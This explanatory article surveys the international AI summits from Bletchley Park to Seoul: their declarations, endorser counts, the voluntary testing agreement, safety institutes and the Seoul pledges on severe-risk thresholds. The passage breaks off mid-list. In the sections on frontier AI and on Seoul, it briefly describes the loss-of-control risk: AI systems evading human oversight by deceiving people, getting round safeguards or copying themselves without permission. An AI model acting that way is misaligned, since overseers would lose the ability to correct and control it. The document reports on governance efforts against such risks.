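# The AI Summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023–2026

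## What the AI summits are

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, together with AI companies, researchers and some civil-society groups, discuss artificial intelligence and issue joint political texts about it. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

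The series has no founding treaty or permanent office, so each host largely decides what its summit is about. The British government chose the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and just over two years later the Indian government chose the spread of AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries.

### How a summit produces a text

An international summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, or of ministers standing in for them. The leaders meet for only a day or two, too short a time to draft anything, so officials settle the text beforehand. Diplomats call each side's lead official a sherpa. The G20, a forum of large economies, describes its sherpas as the leaders' personal representatives, who oversee the negotiations and coordinate most of the work. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had two representatives for Bletchley, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford. They began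 talks with other governments and leading AI companies about two months ahead, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The European Commission needed the member states' permission both to negotiate the Paris summit's statement and to endorse it, so the EU's internal papers show the timetable in some detail. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the steps. The Commission announced in November 2024 that it intended to take part and received its negotiating mandate on 2 December. It showed national delegations drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, collected their written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. The summit opened on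 10 February.

New Delhi followed the same pattern. Eight days before the declaration's official date of 18–19 February 2026, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its wording was already final apart from small corrections of spelling and grammar. What it lacked was the endorsers: the opening line had the word "number" in brackets where the count of countries should go, and the list at the end ran "A", "B", "C". (The published version dropped the count from the opening line altogether.)

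Jessica Galissaire, whom Euronews (2025) interviewed about the Paris statement, said that when so many countries look for their smallest common denominator, the result is often very weak, "or even platitudes". A host that wants to go further can publish its own text. For example, the UK Government, as chair, issued the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the declaration that all the countries present had agreed.

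### What a declaration does and does not bind

Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as a written instrument that sets out international principles and is generally not binding, though it may have political or moral force. States do not sign and ratify declarations. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether it is called a "convention", a "protocol" or something else.

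The AI summit declarations clearly belong in the first group. The EU has a formal category for such texts, "non-binding instrument", and has applied it to the Paris statement, the Bletchley declaration (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2023) and the New Delhi declaration (Austrian Parliament, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). "Endorse" is therefore more accurate than "sign", although newspapers and even official pages often refer to signatories. A government that endorses a declaration publicly agrees to be listed under the text.

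The summit declarations are not legally binding, so the pressure on governments to follow them is political. At Seoul, for instance, the organisers planned to ask some participants for an update on their Bletchley commitments, according to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Endorsing a summit declaration does not enrol a country in the projects that the text mentions. When Italy voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement, it put on record that it would decide later whether to join an AI platform that the statement announced, because too few details were available. Around ninety governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which "takes note" of a charter on access to AI resources. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that only 25 countries and organisations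 endorsed the charter itself.

Unlike most declarations and treaties, a law applies directly to people and companies within a territory, and a regulator or court can punish those who break it, as under the EU's AI Act. Companies at the summits have made voluntary commitments, which are published promises that no law or contract enforces. Sixteen AI companies made one set at Seoul and thirteen made another at New Delhi, by the count of Singh and colleagues. These commitments are separate from the declarations, which only governments and international organisations endorse.

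### Frontier AI and AI safety institutes

The early summits focused on what the British organisers called frontier AI. The UK Government defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today’s most advanced models". A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions without separate training for each job, whereas a narrow system performs only one or a few tasks.

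Because the definition refers to "today's" models and sets no fixed test score or minimum amount of computing power, the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. The systems that counted in 2023 have long since fallen behind it. Governments therefore do not have to rewrite the definition every year, but it is unclear which models it covers at any given moment. Before the summit, the British government acknowledged that it was still working to identify where the frontier lay. The version in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also covers some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

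The interest in these models comes from two dangers. One is misuse, such as someone using a model to help prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom set up the first one at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States and Singapore were among those that followed. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, as Singh and colleagues recount, but both still count as AI safety institutes.

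### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving a very large public its first direct experience of a general-purpose AI model. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, an overview by the law firm Bristows, lists six international bodies that were already working on AI risks: the UN, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20. The OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had issued AI principles in 2019; the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights; the G7 had begun its Hiroshima AI Process in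 May 2023 to agree guidance for developers; and the UN was assembling an advisory body. The UK Government argued that these forums and domestic policy were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs, and that a new summit should complement them by keeping to misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models. The Hiroshima process also dealt with advanced models, so the summit would partly overlap with it. But China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and no existing forum had brought the American and Chinese governments together with the leading companies to discuss the most capable models.

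### The four summits and their endorsers

| Date | Place | Host | Official title | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (1 November 2023); New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) |
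| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (February 2025) |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration, also called the New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations (21 February 2026); 89 countries and 2 organisations (24 February 2026) |

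Other sources give different figures for nearly every row, most often because they treat organisations differently. The EU has endorsed a text at all four summits, and a note at the foot of the Bletchley Declaration states that its references to "countries" include international organisations. The list under that declaration therefore has 29 entries, while the British government's announcement of the agreement (UK Government, 2023) gave the number of countries as 28. At Paris and New Delhi, all 27 EU member states also endorsed separately, so counting the EU there raises the total without adding any territory.

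Country totals for Seoul differ because the summit produced two texts. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU for the next day's ministerial statement. Singh and colleagues describe India as a notable omission at Seoul, which is true of the leaders' declaration, but India is among the countries in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their figure of nine countries for the leaders' declaration is one too low; a list in one of their essays leaves out South Korea, the host.

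Counts of the Paris signatories differ, probably in large part because some governments joined after the first list went out. The list on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has 58 countries and two organisations, for a total of 60. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including organisations.

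The totals also measure different things from one summit to the next. A low number in 2023 or 2024 reflects a short guest list more than reluctance to sign. The British government planned Bletchley for only around 100 participants, and the declaration lists the countries represented there. The Seoul leaders' session was even smaller. The Paris meeting drew participants from more than 100 countries and published a separate list of endorsers, so a government could attend without endorsing.

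Counts of who joined the summit declaration vary most for New Delhi, and most of the differences reflect the dates of the counts. On 21 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That total comprises 89 countries and two organisations, so IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* evidently counts the organisations as countries when it refers to "91 countries".

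The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects. The list includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers, so it probably dates from the days between the two announcements.

Two essays in the Carnegie India collection of 30 April 2026 give different counts. One has "over ninety-two countries and international organizations", while the other has 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD. If the first means 92 endorsers in all, one more country had joined since 24 February; by the second count, three had. The best-supported figure is 89 countries on 24 February, because all 89 can be named from the Belgrade list plus Costa Rica and Guatemala.

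## Bletchley Park, 2023: agreeing that frontier AI carries serious risks

### How the summit came about

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Nothing came of the proposal at the time, but Rishi Sunak took up the idea of a British AI summit five years later. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak and, by Ritchie and colleagues' account, argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI.

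Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the date only as "this autumn". It described the summit's purpose as bringing countries, companies and researchers together to agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI.

A government taskforce handled the technical preparation. It had been set up earlier that year with £100 million, mainly to build British capability in foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June the government shifted its focus to safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. That March, Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology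 secretary, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September the body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), describes it as "a start-up inside government" and argues that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, because companies would otherwise be assessing their own models.

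On 10 August Sunak appointed Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford to handle the summit's diplomacy, which left them little time. Black had been Britain's sherpa at the G7 and G20 and a deputy national security adviser. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which backs people starting technology companies, and the UK Government remarked that hardly anyone from the private sector had held a diplomatic post of this kind. The same day, the law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that the summit still had no final date or guest list, and that nobody outside government could tell who was in charge of it or what it should produce.

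The UK Government published five objectives on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
- a process for continuing international collaboration;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- areas for joint research, including how to evaluate what models can do;
- a showcase of how safe development would allow people everywhere to use AI for good.

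The list includes no new regulator or international body. In June, ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) had reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

### Stated aims and inferred ones

Clifford gave the government's fullest public account of its concern about the danger six days after the summit, when he and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, answered questions from MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He told them that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment. More money generally meant more capability, he said, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what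 a new model would be able to do, and by default a very broad range of people would have access to it.

Sunak made a similar case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), less than a week before the summit. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued for acting, because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the danger.

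The commercial aim is just as well documented. In the same speech, Sunak said that by leading the world in safe AI, Britain would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". The June press release had emphasised OpenAI's and Anthropic's new London offices and the American company Palantir's decision to make the UK its European headquarters for AI development. Clifford saw no conflict between the two aims because he thought people would adopt only safe AI.

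Observers inferred, with some reason, that the summit was meant to make up for influence Britain had lost by leaving the EU, but neither the June announcement nor the October speech presents it that way. In June the UK Government claimed that leaving the EU allowed Britain to "act more quickly and agilely" in a changing market, which is a point about making rules at home. Sunak told London Tech Week on 12 June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) took this as a bid to host a global regulator. Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI* reported that on his Washington trip he had to fend off questions about why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" country. Greenberg, writing for the trade site Digit, concluded that Britain hoped to come out of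 the summit as an "AI superpower". The government had used that phrase in its 2021 AI strategy and its March 2023 white paper, but it was Greenberg who connected it to the summit.

The inference seems sound to me as far as it concerns a global role in general.

Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A country in that position has more to gain than most from convening a summit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* credits the British with creating a dialogue that rose above commercial and strategic rivalry, at least for the moment, but doubts that they could act as an independent arbiter for long because British and American policy and business interests overlap so much.

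### A narrow subject and a short guest list

In its introduction to the summit, the UK Government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from one person to the whole world. It then limited the summit to the misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it, arguing that these risks were new and needed urgent international discussion.

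The UK government set a limit of around 100 participants because it wanted a "small and focused discussion", but about 150 representatives came. For everyone else, it held four official events beforehand with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK, as well as question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

Critics objected that this focus pushed aside the people whom AI was already harming. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* thought the government was still too preoccupied with speculative catastrophes, and groups not included in the summit protested in an open letter. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often gives results no better than chance, so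 he doubted that thinking about long-term risks would achieve much.

Clifford and Mian rejected the division into long-term and short-term risks when they appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clifford said the models that worried them were due within a year. That is a fair reply to Tarassenko on misuse, where the question was what the next models would help people do, but a weaker one on loss of control, which Sunak had called unlikely.

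They also denied that the summit had ignored present harms. One of the opening demonstrations showed a model giving less ambitious advice to a user whose messages suggested a working-class background. The UK Government recorded in its chair's summary that participants disagreed about which risks to put first, and that they wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as those at the frontier. But Clifford conceded that nobody had settled whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues.

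The government's other defence, that domestic regulators and existing international bodies were dealing with present harms, was weaker. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian could not tell him. Clark also noted that a voluntary scheme for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms had produced only six reports in over a year. The committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but there was none in the King's Speech, which set out the government's legislative programme five days after the summit. Sunak had said in October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", for which Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man". The summit's narrow scope would have been easier to defend if it had been clear that other bodies were dealing with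 all the problems it excluded.

### What the Bletchley Declaration commits governments to

The declaration opens with the benefits of AI, then turns to its risks in areas of daily life such as housing, employment and justice. The governments affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing issues including bias, privacy, fairness and human oversight, and they warn about deceptive content.

The passage on frontier AI is more pointed. In the text the UK Government published, the governments trace the risks to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", which they say arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation, which frontier models may amplify. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The text does not use the word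 "extinction", which had appeared in the experts' statement in May.

Governments "resolve" to do something in four places:

| What governments resolve to do | How the wording limits it | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Work together so that AI is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | They may do so through existing forums | Very little, since every endorser already belonged to some such forum |
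| Intensify cooperation on frontier risks and widen it to more countries | They will act only "as appropriate" | Withdrawing from cooperation altogether |
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | No budget or institution; existing collaborations count | Refusing all support for such research |
| Sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research | No required level of effort | Leaving the dialogue or stopping the research |

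The Bletchley Declaration leaves policy to each country. Governments agree to build "respective risk-based policies" and accept that they may classify risks and respond to them differently, depending on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The British government had called its own policy "pro-innovation" since 2021.

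A government could have endorsed the declaration on 1 November 2023 and then passed no AI law, tested no model and set up no new research programme without clearly breaking any clause, as long as it kept attending meetings and did not cut off research it already supported. The declaration contains no deadline, sum of money or capability threshold to measure a government against, and governments only "look forward to" the next meeting. Clifford told MPs that the declaration created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement.

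The declaration's firmest language concerns companies, which did not endorse it. Governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. But they only "encourage" developers to disclose their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

The endorsers did gain a shared description of the problem. Clifford told MPs that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious when negotiations began, and that the British had to keep the text fairly general. That was probably necessary for a first agreement that included both the United States and China. A government that had endorsed the words "catastrophic harm" would find it awkward to dismiss the subject later, though nothing stopped it from doing so.

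### The agreement on testing before release

On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller session of governments that the British considered like-minded, together with leading developers. China, which had been part of the first day, was not in it. The result was a separate statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which lists these participants:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom.
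- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Clifford spoke of nine developers, evidently counting Google and its subsidiary DeepMind as one. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British added Mistral, a young French company that publishes its models openly, and Elon Musk's xAI.

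He gave MPs two reasons for involving the state. First, companies do not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. Second, a company with rivals close behind would lose customers with every month it spent testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious competitor then.

The statement is worded much more weakly than most descriptions of it suggest. The participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers collaborating on testing. Governments acknowledge an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their own countries. They "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing capacity, and they plan to share results where they can do so safely. The tests should cover risks to national security, public safety and society, and take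 place both before and after release. But no company commits in the text to handing over a model, and the text has no provision for delaying or stopping a release if a test finds something dangerous.

The government's other accounts go further. According to the chair's summary by the UK Government, the companies agreed to "support" independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models. Clifford told MPs that the statement showed that the companies had agreed to provide access for tests of extreme national-security risks. That may well have been the understanding in the room, but the published statement does not include it. Clifford also acknowledged that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) likewise described the agreement as non-binding. Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety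 Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* that Sunak expected binding requirements would probably be necessary later.

Actual access depended on separate contracts. Three leading labs had agreed during the summer to let the British taskforce examine their models, and in November the two sides were still negotiating the details. The British were not asking for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They aimed to test each model in the form the public would get, so a chatbot through its chat window and an openly published model in full. The labs also agreed not to use the testers' questions to train future models.

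Some participants wanted to go further than voluntary testing. The UK Government listed their proposals in its chair's summary and left them for later summits. The proposals included putting the voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training, and treating certain models as dangerous until their developers had shown otherwise. The last proposal would have reversed the burden of proof, since under the agreed statement testers have to find the danger.

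### Safety institutes, a scientific report and the next hosts

The summit's most concrete result was the British AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced it on 26 October and launched it on 2 November. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as preventing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first job was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Mian told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade, but he would not yet call it fully operational.

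In London on 1 November, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CSIS saw the two institutes as complementary, with the British one working at the edge of research and the American one turning an existing framework for managing AI risk into practical tests and guidance for regulators. Clark noted that the American guidance would cover watermarks on AI-generated content and discrimination by algorithms. The American institute would therefore help deal directly with some of the present harms that the British one had mostly left to other bodies.

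On 27 October, before the summit opened, the British government published a guide to emerging safety practices, and seven developers published their own safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Governments also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The UK Government's *State of the Science Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set the terms for the report, which would summarise existing research on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and provided the secretariat. Participating countries would nominate experts to an advisory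 panel. The list of countries attached to these terms includes Mexico, which is missing from the list under the declaration.

Aaron Bell, another MP on the committee, worried that such a report would be out of date as soon as 28 countries had agreed on it. Clifford replied that this was why the British had pushed to hold the next summit in six months instead of a year. South Korea would co-host that one, as a small virtual meeting, and France would host the next full summit about a year after Bletchley.

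Bell also asked whether those summits would stay focused on safety. Clifford said that the British had pitched them to both governments as AI safety summits, and that both had accepted on that basis, but that the subject "will be for the hosts". After the hearing he left for Paris to hand over to the French negotiators.

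## Seoul, 2024: the pledge to define severe-risk thresholds

The second summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president, and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls it a "mini summit", with lower attendance and somewhat less press coverage. The Korean hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual.

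At Seoul, companies and governments each promised to define how much risk from frontier AI would be too much. Governments had agreed at Bletchley that the technology could do catastrophic harm, but they had not agreed on a threshold.

### What a severe-risk threshold is

A threshold is a level of risk or capability, fixed in advance, above which a developer has to take extra precautions. The companies at Seoul undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A developer whose model reaches such a threshold can therefore add safeguards, and has to stop only if they are not enough. Some researchers also propose "red lines", which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) defines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

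A risk threshold, one of three common forms of threshold, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In aviation, for example, the American regulator wants the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer committing to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

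A computation threshold is a set amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, rescinded in January 2025, used 10²⁶. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains the appeal of such thresholds: governments can ask about computation before training, but often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. But computation is only a rough measure of risk. Cohere, a developer with a commercial interest in the question, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more computation does not necessarily mean more risk. Most experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that computation alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptable.

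An invented example shows how far the three forms can diverge. Suppose that a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that the model can carry out a whole cyber attack on a reasonably well-defended company network without human help. To find the risk, the company can use a formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

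Without the model, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year by one route. To succeed, an attacker has to get in (50% likely), reach the valuable systems (40%), and steal the data before anyone notices (10%). Each probability assumes success at the earlier stages, so the overall chance of success is their product, 2%. At $2 million per success, the expected harm is $400 million a year.

When the company sells the model to the public as an online service, attempts rise to 12,000 and the chance of getting away with the data rises from 10% to 15%. The overall chance of success becomes 3%, and the expected harm becomes $720 million a year, which is $320 million more than without the model. Suppose that the added harm would double if the company instead published the weights, allowing users to copy the model and remove its safeguards.

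| Threshold | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | 5 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 10²⁶ operations (former US order) | 5 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| Can attack a reasonably well-defended network unaided | It can | Above |
| $500 million of added harm a year, online service | $320 million | Below |
| $500 million of added harm a year, open weights | $640 million | Above |

Real frameworks differ in the same way. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's "High" level for cyber attacks with Google DeepMind's equivalent. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on added expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's test without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

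### Three texts and who stood behind them

The Seoul Declaration, endorsed by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, does not mention thresholds. The leaders "note" the companies' commitments, and in an annex they express a shared ambition to build an international network of AI safety institutes. CSIS considered the network one of the summit's two substantive results.

A day later, 27 countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. This larger group included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement. The longer text covers safety, innovation and inclusivity, and its safety passages contain the governments' pledge on thresholds.

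The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, and sixteen companies initially agreed to them. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policies, includes the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China.

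The total later rose to twenty. The UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that officials added further organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) names two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, among the twenty.

### What the companies promised

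The companies' text amounts to a procedure, which starts before a model exists and can end with the company abandoning it:

1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is if not. Other "trusted actors" should have a say in where the thresholds lie, including the company's home government "as appropriate".
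3. It lays down in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may change how the model behaves, for example, or guard the unreleased weights more closely. It goes on developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.
4. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
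5. It publishes all this in a safety framework before the summit in France.

The companies also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the procedure, and to be open about how they were applying it. They could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they were still expected to share more with governments in private.

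The promise to stop was the main advance on Bletchley, where the statement on testing had no provision for delaying a release, whatever the tests found. The promise also covers development, so in principle a company could have to abandon a model during training. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the companies' task as setting limits "beyond which they won't release their models", which omits development and the option of reducing the risk first.

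However, the company itself makes nearly every judgement. It chooses the kind of threshold, which can be based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, "and/or other relevant risk factors". It also decides whether the remaining risk is low enough, and it can revise its approach later as long as it publishes its reasons. The only firm requirement for the thresholds themselves is that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached them. The commitments were voluntary, and by November 2025 eight of the twenty companies had still not published a framework.

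### The governments' own pledge

The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

They had already identified two such capabilities. The first was meaningfully helping non-state groups to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. Cyber attacks, one of the main concerns at Bletchley, were not among these examples.

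The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". That is a generous reading of the ministers' text, which does not say that the thresholds would be shared. A government could have fulfilled the pledge by making a proposal that all the others rejected. Still, the pledge had a subject and a deadline, which none of the resolutions in the Bletchley Declaration did. Belfield, writing four months after Seoul, hoped that later summits would turn such agreements into common standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency had begun with limited rules for small reactors and expanded them.

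The deadline passed without any agreed thresholds. The nearest thing to follow-up was work by the OECD, which opened a consultation two months after Seoul and later extended the closing date from 10 September to 1 October 2024, according to its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Only 45 people took part. The OECD also surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements about thresholds, working with researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The survey was useful, but it collected the views of individual experts. Many of the governments behind the Seoul pledge, such as India, Kenya and Singapore, do not belong to the OECD.

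On 7 February 2025 the OECD and the British AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session outside Paris, as an official side event of the summit. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the British institute and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, among others, but no ministers. The organisers' account, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions about how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what to do once a model crosses a threshold. The governments had set out to answer much the same questions in May 2024.

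The Paris summit also paid little attention to the companies' commitments. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticises the French organisers for not including in the programme any follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. Governments did not fulfil their own pledge later that year either. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recalled the Seoul goal and found that nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

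### The case for setting thresholds in advance

The failure to agree would matter less if thresholds were a bad idea. The argument for them runs roughly like this:

1. A future model could do severe harm, and nobody can be sure what a model can do until its developer has trained it.
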